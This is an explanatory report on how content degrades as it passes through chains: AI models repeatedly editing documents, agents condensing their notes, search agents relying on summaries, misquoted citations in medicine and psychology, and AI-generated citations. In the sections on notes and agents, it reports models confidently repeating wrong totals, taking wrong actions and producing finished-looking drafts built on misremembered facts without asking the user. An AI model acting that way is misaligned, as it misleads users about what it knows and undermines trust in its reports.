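Few real documents go through 100 models, so the early steps of these experiments are more relevant to everyday use. The researchers did not always measure those steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara, for example, scored certainty only at every tenth step, so their results don't show how much it changes over the first three.

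| Experiment | Task and model | Result in a short chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Share the important parts; Gemini 3.0 Flash | About half the hedges and claims gone after 1 step, and half the percentages, quotes and durations after 1–3 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translate into Thai and back; Llama 3.1 8B | In the lorry article, small errors after 2 rounds and a different story after 10 |
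| *Faithful, Not Corrective* | Pass on everything; DeepSeek-V4-Flash | At least 97% of facts left after 6 steps |
| *Faithful, Not Corrective* | Pass on everything; Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61–82% of facts left after 6 steps |

In the library story, 12 of the 26 details were of kinds with a half-life of three steps or less. About six of those would have been gone by step 3, leaving at most about 20 details. More than half the names and dates were still there at step 5. A reader at that point would probably learn what the city had decided and what it would cost, but would find much less of the evidence and disagreement.

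This pattern comes from one article and one model. Liu's experiment with game-playing agents is a useful check because it used models from late 2026. Its chains were only eight agents long. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra. At those rates, 50% to 56% of the correct rules in one note would still be correct five notes later.

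Each agent could discover rules as well as lose them. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next about 15% of the time. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of rules stated correctly rose to 50% by the fifth note and then stopped rising, because gains and losses roughly balanced. If a chain gains 14% of the missing rules at each step and loses 11% of the correct ones, the share of correct rules levels off at 14 / (14 + 11), or 56%, which is close to what Liu found.

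After eight rounds, most of the chains did about as well as a single agent with its full history did after four. The two strongest models lost 19% and 26% of what a single agent would have learned, compared with 30% to 48% for the four weaker ones. gpt-6.1-sol lost almost nothing in games that a single agent could solve within two rounds, and lost the most in games that took the agent five or more rounds or that it never solved. The weaker models lost the most in games that the strongest ones handled easily. Better models lost little in short chains when the material was simple, but they still lost information when the task was near the limit of their ability.

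## Do errors build up when AI agents edit documents and condense their own notes?

Errors build up in both kinds of work. In a large test of repeated editing, three of the best models of early 2026 damaged about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits, mostly in a few large failures. Agents that repeatedly condense their own notes can lose facts they had recorded correctly. If an agent keeps a wrong conclusion in its notes but drops the evidence behind it, it often cannot fix the mistake even when someone points it out.

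### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Grading a long series of edits is difficult because someone would normally have to prepare the correct version of the document after each one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by pairing every edit with one that reverses it. For example, they asked a model to split a nonprofit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then gave it a second instruction to merge the files back into one in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

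Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python programming. The documents are real and contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each set comes with five to ten pairs of edits and related files that the model does not need. In the main experiment, a model made ten round trips, or 20 edits. For each edit, it saw only the current files, with no record of earlier requests. No instruction in this transmission chain requires the model to lose content, so length limits cannot explain the losses as they might in a chain of summaries.

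The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

where s is the original document, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to calculate it. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" costs nothing, but changing it to "800 g" costs a lot. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that exactly a quarter of the words are wrong. More general measures were poor substitutes. When GPT-5.4 rated how well two versions matched in meaning, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with these scores on the harder cases.

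A high score does not prove that the model edited well, because a half-finished edit may be easier to undo. In a large sample of edits, a judging model found that the models had at least partly attempted 94% of them, but about one edit in six was only a partial attempt, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### What 20 edits do to a document

All 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested lost content. The table shows the average scores of six of them.

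| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

After 20 edits, the average loss was about 25% for the first three models and about 50% for all 19. A short test would not have predicted the final order. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi was 16 points ahead by the end.

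The losses slowed with repeated round trips. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept losing the same share each time, it would have ended at 56%. The slowdown may be partly because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after making and undoing the same edit ten times, compared with 67% when the edits varied. A document that goes through ten different edits may therefore lose more than the main results suggest.

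In runs of 100 edits, the loss of content slowed but did not stop. GPT-5.4 scored 73% after 20 edits, 66% after 50 and 59% after 100. The three other models in this experiment also kept losing content, and the weakest, GPT-4.1, finished at 33%.

The kind of document made a large difference. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 met this standard for Python code, but in every other field most models fell short. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents with repetitive structure, such as chemical records, survived better than ordinary prose. The researchers connect this to training, since developers can automatically check whether code works and reward the model when it does.

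Longer documents and unneeded files also lowered scores slightly at first, and by more as edits accumulated. In a test with five kinds of documents, GPT-5.4 finished with 91% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% for documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the unneeded files from the main experiment raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20.

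Some errors directly caused later failures. In the worst-scoring round trips, the model could not carry out about 8% of the edit instructions because earlier errors had removed the content those instructions referred to.

### A few large failures

The averages fell smoothly, but a typical document came through several round trips nearly intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip as a critical failure. Such failures accounted for 81% to 97% of each model's total loss, with GPT-5.4 at 81%. This is close to the pattern of rare large failures described earlier.

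A good first round trip was weak evidence that a document would stay intact. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, but by the tenth, 55% of its runs had had at least one, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models scored better mainly because they had fewer of these failures and had them later. Some of the drops in score may overstate the damage, since one formatting error can keep the scoring program from reading a large part of a file that a person could still understand.

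To find out what kind of damage the models did, the researchers counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after the edits. If n<sub>ref</sub> is the original number and n<sub>gen</sub> the later one, the share still present is

c = min(n<sub>gen</sub> / n<sub>ref</sub>, 1)

and for a score of s, the total loss of 1 − s splits into 1 − c for deletion and c − s for alteration. For example, suppose a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and a score of 0.7. Deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and alteration for the other 0.2.

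Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the Claude 4.6 models. This makes the better models' errors harder to notice, because altering entries doesn't shorten the document. The count may exaggerate the contrast, since an invented entry can offset a deleted one. When the researchers instead labeled individual failures by type, deletion accounted for between 28% of them for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a smaller gap.

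### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full, so they could alter parts unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average after 20 edits and by 3 points for GPT-5.4. The models took in two to five times as much text with the tools, which may have made the work harder.

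In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and then writing it out again still passes the text through the model. Many coding agents have a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file untouched. The objection is strong for small corrections, where such a command would protect nearly the whole document, but weaker for tasks like splitting and merging a ledger, which involve every entry. The models could also have made exact replacements by running code. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and still did slightly worse than it did without tools.

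The researchers replied to the wider discussion that month in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe their tool setup as simplified and the experiment as a stress test with little human checking. They also argue that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and field-specific tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the reply includes no measurements of them.

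Newer models score much higher. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, before the GPT-6 models in Liu's experiment with game-playing agents, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now. The pattern of occasional large failures may persist even as scores improve. A model that fails half as often will still sometimes fail badly, and people may check its work less.

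### How an agent condenses its notes

An agent's working record grows with every message, search result and action. Compaction keeps it short and usually works like this:

1. The record approaches a length limit.
2. The agent's software asks a model to summarize it, often within a fixed number of words.
3. The summary replaces the older part of the record. Some systems keep the latest messages word for word.
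4. The agent continues from the summary, and the record grows again.
5. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the old summary together with everything added since.

A fact from the beginning of a long task goes through every compaction, while a recent fact may have gone through only one. The model also has to select what to keep before the agent's later needs are clear.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* tested this with simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. The user mentioned personal facts in the first eight sessions, and by session 50 the conversations contained about 122,000 tokens. In one version, a model rewrote its whole summary after every session. In another, it kept the latest session word for word and merged the older ones into a summary. The model was instructed to preserve every name, number and date, but the summary was usually limited to 2% of the length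 of the original conversations. If a summary was more than 10% over the limit, the model had one chance to rewrite it, and then the software cut off the end.

The researchers compared these summaries with two other kinds of memory. The first was a notebook in which the model could add, change or delete separate notes. The second stored the complete conversations and let the assistant search them. The table gives the share of the early facts that were missing from the memory after 50 sessions.

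| Kind of memory | GPT-4o mini | gpt-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary rewritten after every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notebook of separate notes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Complete conversations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newest models kept almost all the facts when they used a notebook but lost more than half when they had to keep rewriting a short summary. The notebook's instructions set no word limit, so this difference does not show how much of the loss came from repeated rewriting and how much from lack of space. A single summary of all 50 sessions, written at the same short length, would have separated the two causes.

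The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 lost more facts from both kinds of summary than Haiku 4.5 did. When Haiku 5.5 took over a summary that Haiku 4.5 had kept for 30 sessions in the "latest session plus a summary" format, the share of stored facts left at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. Upgrading the model behind an assistant could therefore cause the assistant to lose facts about its users.

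Storing the complete conversations and searching them did not solve the problem either. With gpt-6-luna, an assistant that did this answered only 62% of questions about the early facts correctly at session 50. As the conversations grew, its searches more often returned similar facts about other people. When the same model read the entire history, it answered 94% correctly. For this model and this length of history, reading everything worked better than either compaction or search.

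### How notes lose a fact

The mention of the skincare brand described earlier moved toward the end of a growing summary until the software cut it off. After that, the assistant said at sessions 35 and 40 that the brand was not specified, named the wrong brand at session 45, and said at session 50 that it did not have the information.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* also tracks the same fact in a notebook kept by GPT-4o mini, which lost it in two stages. The model first recorded the brand as a "preferred store". From session 12, the only note about cosmetics concerned a neighbor's favorite brand. Because of the first error, the assistant named that brand when the user asked about their own, although the correct name was still in the notebook. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in one update and left five, which did more damage than any gradual loss. Later notes described the tastes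 of a colleague and a college roommate, and the assistant attributed first one and then the other to the user.

A note can also go wrong by leaving out what a sentence refers to. In one case, a user said that their budget app worked with a bank called ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentioned a different app, which belonged to someone named Alex and worked with StarlingBank. One memory system stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" as a separate note, without recording what "it" was. A rewritten summary dropped ZephyrBank and said that the user was looking into Alex's app. Six of the seven memory systems compared led gpt-6-luna to name StarlingBank as the user's bank. Three of the six still had the right information in storage, so better searching would have fixed those answers. The other three had failed to record it properly or had lost it.

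### When the conclusion outlives the evidence

Notes can also preserve an error. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a model could still correct an error after condensing its notes. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon falsely stated that the pens cost $27 altogether, so the model calculated a total of $55, and several more turns reinforced this answer. The next session began with only a short note about the conversation. Kwon then told the model where the mistake was, without giving the right answer.

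The measure is the share of cases in which the model recovered:

RR = P(M(m, δ) = y* | the model had reached a wrong answer)

Here M is the model, m is the note, δ is the correction and y* is the right answer. Kwon compared three kinds of notes. The first kept the wrong total and dropped the prices and quantities, and the second did the reverse. The third was the first note padded with irrelevant text until it was at least as long as the second.

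With the first note, a correction was useless because the model had nothing to recalculate from. This was true for both a small model with 8 billion parameters and one of the best available. The extra text in the third note made no difference. With the second note, the model could usually recover. The success rate was 49% to 88% when a weaker model wrote such notes from a one-line instruction, and 100% when a top model wrote them.

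When the notes gave a wrong total without the prices needed to recalculate it, four of the eight models Kwon tested confidently repeated that total, although they declined to answer when they had no notes at all. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both cases. But when they had to fill in a form that offered no way to decline, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. They never entered it when they had no notes, but then they had no way of knowing it, and the form may have led them to enter some other wrong number instead.

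A stronger model helped most when the note kept part of the evidence. Its recovery rate was then 46 percentage points higher than a weaker model's, but it had no advantage when the note kept all of the evidence or none of it. Kwon also found that one such error spread through later notes, and that pointing it out no longer helped.

Kwon planted these errors, so the experiment does not show how often agents make them on their own. A shopping list is also unusually easy to save because the evidence is hardly longer than the conclusion, whereas a judgment might rest on 40 pages of testimony. But Liu's game-playing agents made their own mistakes and also tended to carry them from one note to the next.

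### When the agent acts on its notes

In a plain relay, a wrong detail changes what later messages contain. An agent also uses its notes to decide what to do, so an error can change which evidence it sees next. In another of Kwon's tests, an agent had to choose where to fire a series of shots. Without a record of its earlier shots, it repeated one 77% to 91% of the time and never said it did not know.

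Carrying out a task can also hide the error. In one test, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* replaced direct questions with requests that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell, and most of the wrong replies looked like finished drafts. In only a minority of them did the agent ask the user for the missing information.

Kwon found that models' errors also depended on which actions were available. In simulated customer service tasks, models received notes that kept a wrong conclusion without its evidence. When the best models had the option to pass the case on, they did so, and took the wrong action at most 7% of the time. Several open models and GPT-4o mini took it 78% to 96% of the time with the same option. Without that option, three of the four best models took the wrong action, and only Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

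Search agents depend on their notes even more directly. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IterSynth*, describe an agent in which one language model alternates between two roles. The planner chooses what to search for, and the synthesizer reads the results and updates a running summary. At turn t, the planner sees only

s<sub>t</sub> = (q, M<sub>t</sub>)

where q is the user's question and M<sub>t</sub> is the current summary. It does not see the web pages or its own earlier searches. Whatever the synthesizer leaves out or gets wrong therefore affects the next search.

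Suppose an agent is asked who designed a certain theater, and its summary gives the wrong city. The planner will include that city in its next search and may find pages about another theater. Those pages will match the summary, so the agent will seem to have more support for its mistake. A missing fact is often easier to recover from than a wrong one because it leaves a gap. If the planner notices the gap, it can search again, since the original pages are still online.

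Wu and colleagues warn that summaries can discard useful information and preserve misleading material, but agents that keep everything can run out of room. They tested agents that use the common ReAct method, which keeps a model's reasoning, searches and results in one growing record. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, these agents ran out of room before finishing in more than 59% of attempts, even with space for about 64,000 tokens.

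Even without special training, existing models such as Claude Opus 4.5 consistently did better with their summary-based method than with ReAct, by up to 10 percentage points on a Chinese version of the test. The method also separates planning from reading, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. But when a search would otherwise run out of room, an agent with imperfect notes can do better than one that keeps everything.

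## What happens when people pass on sources they have not read?

People who pass on a source without reading it repeat whatever the last person got wrong about it, and enough repetition can make a weak claim look well established. About one citation in six in medical journals misstates its source in some way. In two well-documented cases, such errors spread widely. But in a large comparison, authors who also cited an intermediary paper reported the original only slightly less faithfully, on average, than those who did not.

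The planner in a search agent has to rely on its summary because it is not given the pages that were summarized. A scientist who cites a paper or a reader who shares a news story can usually open the original, so a chain of secondhand accounts forms only when they don't.

### How often citations misstate their sources

A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the statement that cites it, whether or not the statement uses quotation marks. Researchers measure how common these errors are by checking a sample of journal citations against their sources. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error. An estimated 11.9% of references had a major error, meaning the source did not support the claim at all, and 11.5% had a minor one.

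Ten years later, the same two researchers pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) put the total error rate at 16.9%, with major errors at 8.0% and minor errors at 7.8%. One major error was a statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The sources cited for it never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

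The total is lower because Baethge and Jergas counted errors differently. Many studies divided the number of errors by the number of entries in the reference list, but authors cite the average entry about 1.56 times. If 100 references appear 156 times in the text and 25 of those citations are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per citation. Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this. When they recalculated the 2015 estimate the same way, it came to 17.0%, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

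Results vary so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Minor errors are also partly a matter of opinion. In the one study that let Jergas and Baethge compare the two kinds, the people checking citations agreed poorly about the minor ones. The rate of major errors, about one citation in 12, is therefore more dependable.

Psychology has similar problems. Cobb and colleagues (2024) checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals against the works they cited. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that about 19% of the claims left out an important nuance or misrepresented the work. Half of those, or 9.5% of all the claims, completely mischaracterized the work, according to *Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026).

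A supplement by Cobb and colleagues, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, gives examples of both kinds. One article called joint replacement "a risk factor for the development of chronic opioid use", but the cited study had found lasting use mainly among patients already taking opioids before surgery. Another article cited a study as support for the "immigrant paradox", the idea that first-generation immigrants take fewer risks than later generations, although that study had found "no evidence of an immigrant paradox".

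Such errors also reach courts through the briefs that the American Psychological Association sends judges about research relevant to their cases. Marcus and colleagues (2025) found that 7% of the citations in these briefs completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers, according to the commentary *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025).

These rates are in the same range as the 11% of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews, although the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. Even a faithful AI summary of a medical review can repeat the review's own misstatements. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI trained on the written record may spread existing quotation errors, and they suspect that theirs is one of the last estimates that AI has barely affected.

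### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) followed one claim through an entire literature, rather than treating each citation separately as an error rate does. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein then damages the fibers. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established.

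Greenberg collected the English-language papers in the medical index PubMed that discussed whether β amyloid or its precursors were abnormally present in these fibers. He found 242 papers up to October 2007 and mapped the 675 citations that linked them.

He then compared ten papers that reported original data. Four supported the claim, and all four came from one laboratory. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibers in 28 of them. The other seven patients had at most five affected fibers each, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

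Rivalry between laboratories does not explain the imbalance. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones.

Greenberg named several ways in which citations had distorted the evidence:

| Term | What authors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored papers that conflicted with the claim | The six critical papers shared 6% of the citations. |
| Amplification | Supported the claim by citing papers with no data on it | Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all citation paths. |
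| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | One study found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three papers cited the study as confirmation. |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that precede other damage. |
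| Dead end citation | Cited a paper that does not address the claim | This was true of 9 of the 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears. |

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper back to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly because each new paper adds paths through everything it cites. If a review cites four experiments and 50 papers then cite the review, those papers add 200 paths to the data without adding any data. A reader could find the claim in dozens of articles that all depend on the same four experiments.

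Checking individual citations for accuracy would expose the last three distortions in the table but would miss citation bias, because each citation of a supportive paper could be correct. To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. He identified authoritative papers using a method like the one search engines use for web pages. Five of the six critical papers counted as authorities in the simulated literature, compared with none in the real one.

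The distortions also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all of which had won funding. Eight contained biased citations or claims that the cited papers did not establish. One proposal justified its focus on β amyloid by the early build-up of the precursor protein, but the two papers it cited had described that build-up only as hypothesized or likely.

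Greenberg did not test whether β amyloid damages muscle, so his study shows that confidence in the claim exceeded the evidence for it, not that the claim is false. The study also covers only one claim, which he chose because it mattered to patients and guided research in his specialty. A map of citations cannot show which authors read the critical papers and decided not to cite them.

### A five-sentence letter about addiction

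In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction. They concluded that, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals, addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. The letter doesn't mention doses, the length of treatment or any follow-up after patients went home.

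*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reports 608 later citations of the letter named in its title. Eleven other letters that the same journal printed around that time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers read how each citing article described the letter's findings. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in the hospital. A few made much stronger claims. One article, which CBS News quotes, said that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

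Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. By then, doctors were hearing that opioids were safe for chronic pain, which can mean months or years of treatment at home, but the letter had no evidence about patients treated this way.

Leung and colleagues did not trace who had copied from whom, so their study does not show how many of the citing authors had read the letter. But the letter's title omits both of its limits, that the patients were in hospital and that they had no earlier addiction. Someone who saw only the title in another paper's reference list could have written what most of the 608 articles said.

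Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Prescription opioids killed more than 183,000 people in the United States between 1999 and 2015. Counting citations cannot show how many prescriptions the letter influenced, and doctors had other sources of false reassurance. In 2007, the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Jick later said he regretted how others had used the letter, as WNYC reported in *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. The journal added an editor's note to the letter in 2017, but by then few new articles were citing it with approval.

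### How many references do authors copy?

Misprints can be used to estimate how often authors copy a reference from another paper's list. If two authors give the same wrong page number, probably one copied it from the other or both copied it from a common source. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, applied this idea to twelve famous physics papers. One of them, a 1973 paper by J.M. Kosterlitz and D.J. Thouless, had 4,301 citations, and 196 of these contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of the misprints were different, and the most common wrong page number appeared 78 times.

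Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. At least T − D authors repeated someone else's misprint. If the other D authors took the reference from the original paper, the share who did so is

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 = 0.23

which means that about 77% copied it.

The first author to make a particular misprint may also have been copying, in this case from a correct reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that this barely changes the result. Each misprint spread to an average of

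n<sub>p</sub> = (T − D) / D = 3.4

further papers. Correct references should spread at the same rate, because an author who copies one does not know whether it contains a mistake. Each reference taken from the original therefore leads to about 3.4 copies, and the share taken from the original is 1 / (1 + n<sub>p</sub>), which again equals D / T. A further correction for new mistakes made while copying lowers R slightly, to 0.22.

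Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy 70% to 90% of references. Their computer simulations produced estimates in this range for nine of the twelve papers and estimates of 51% to 69% for the other three.

Critics objected that someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. A physicist might study an article closely and then paste its details from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rule this out, but they consider it simplest to assume that people who copied a reference had not read the work. That assumption is doubtful, because copying is just as convenient for someone who has read the paper. Authors who repeat their own misprint in several articles also inflate the estimate.

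The method shows where authors got the details of a reference, but not whether they described the paper correctly. A misprinted reference also still refers to a real paper, unlike one invented by an AI model.

Similar wording is better evidence that an author relied on another paper's description. In *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, Liu, Xu and Huang (2026) compared sentences from papers on a class of cancer drugs in which two papers cited the same source but neither cited the other. They flagged a pair when the sentences were similar enough and the papers shared at least ten references. Only 0.3% of about 2.1 million pairs met both conditions, and experts agreed with 85 of a sample of 100.

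This small percentage is consistent with the much larger estimate from misprints, because even when copying is common, most pairs of papers did not copy from each other. Suppose 100 papers cite a source and every paper after the first copies its description from one earlier paper. The 100 papers form 4,950 pairs, but in only 99 of these, or 2%, did one paper copy from the other.

### Do the errors compound?

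Liesefeld and colleagues traced a claim that grew stronger over several steps. Psychologists often combine the speed and accuracy of people's responses into one number, the inverse efficiency score. It is the average time for correct responses divided by the share of responses that were correct. Someone who averages 600 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 667, and lower scores are better.

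Many researchers credit the formula to a 1978 chapter by James Townsend and F. Gregory Ashby, but the chapter does not contain it. Townsend himself made this mistake in a later paper, and 19 papers made it in 2023 alone. The formula appears in Townsend and Ashby's 1983 book, where they used it "for illustrative purposes" in a theoretical argument. The first study to apply the formula reported that Townsend and Ashby "suggest using" it. A later study converted its data "following the recommendation" of the book, and another article called the score "a standard way" to combine the two measures.

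One of the score's main uses is to separate real improvement from a choice to work more slowly and carefully, and simulations have since shown that it does this poorly. John Christie, who wrote *Telephone Games* with two others, had named the score in his master's thesis.

Researchers choose cases like these because something went badly wrong, so the cases don't show how often errors build up. Liu, Xu and Huang cite a study of frequently cited biomedical papers, which found that about a fifth of the inaccurate citations were related to an existing chain of inaccurate ones. If that share is typical, most inaccurate citations are new mistakes.

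Chen and colleagues looked for compounding on a much larger scale. From about 42 million English-language papers, they selected sentences that appeared to report a finding from a single cited work. They used a trained model to compare each sentence with the results and conclusions in that work, scoring how closely the scientific information matched from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Because authors rarely indicate which sentence a citation refers to, the researchers kept only the best match for each citing sentence. Most of the roughly 13 million resulting pairs scored close to 3.5.

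They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair cited only the original. The other also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original.

On a scale from 1 to 5, papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average. By comparison, two examples printed by Chen and colleagues scored 4.1 and 2.8, a difference about 22 times as large.

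The average difference can be small even when a few papers contain serious distortions. If 5% of the papers with an intermediary scored 1.2 points lower and the rest were unaffected, the average difference would also be 0.06. The scoring model can also miss important changes. In the example that scored 4.1, the original study had linked exposure to music and speech during pregnancy to fewer autistic-like behaviors in children. The later paper said that such exposure "might prevent" autistic traits, which turns an association into a possible cause.

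The comparison cannot show that the intermediary caused the lower scores. Authors may cite a paper without having read it, and those who cite several papers on a topic may write more general sentences for other reasons. The measured difference could also be too small, because some authors who cited only the original may have relied on an intermediary without mentioning it.

Chen and colleagues also found that when the intermediary scored low, the paper citing it tended to score low too. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but some findings are hard to restate in one sentence, so two authors who both read the original could score low without influencing each other. The study also covers only one intermediary at a time, so it does not show whether the loss grows along a longer chain.

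Other results fit the idea that people describe a source better when they know it well. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field and papers that were free to read.

### Readers who do not open the link

Ordinary readers also pass on sources they have not read. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person had not clicked the link. People did this more often with politically extreme content and content that matched their own views. Some may have read the article elsewhere, and a click does not prove that someone read it. Still, many who shared without clicking probably knew only the headline and short preview, like an author who has seen only the title of the 1980 letter.

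AI summaries in search results give people another reason not to open a source. The Pew Research Center (2025) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and reported the results in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

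Google showed summaries more often for full questions, which a short answer may settle anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference in clicks that Pew found. The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison. Xu and colleagues later found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of Google's overviews, and most people who read such a claim would not have opened the page where they could have checked it.

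## What happens when AI text becomes the source or the training data of later AI?

Errors in published AI text can reach later models through search or through training. When a model finds the text online and summarizes it, an error goes straight into the new answer. Several documented cases show such reuse, but not how fast errors grow. The text can also become training data for the next model. Models trained repeatedly on AI text alone lose rare content first and then most of their variety. Keeping the original human data limits the damage, but researchers disagree about how much new human data a model needs.

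### A consulting report with unreliable sources

The search loop starts when someone publishes text that contains an error. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents in customer service. Five of its 45 citations were accurate, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 seemed to point to a real source but had an altered title or other invented details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, but it published its verdict on each citation, so readers can check its work.

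Many of the real sources did not support the report's claims either. GPTZero compared 33 of them with the report's text and judged that 14 did not support it and seven supported it only partially. The source cited for the claim that a Japanese railway company uses AI agents to recommend trips was a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The source about the telecom company KPN described human agents, not AI agents.

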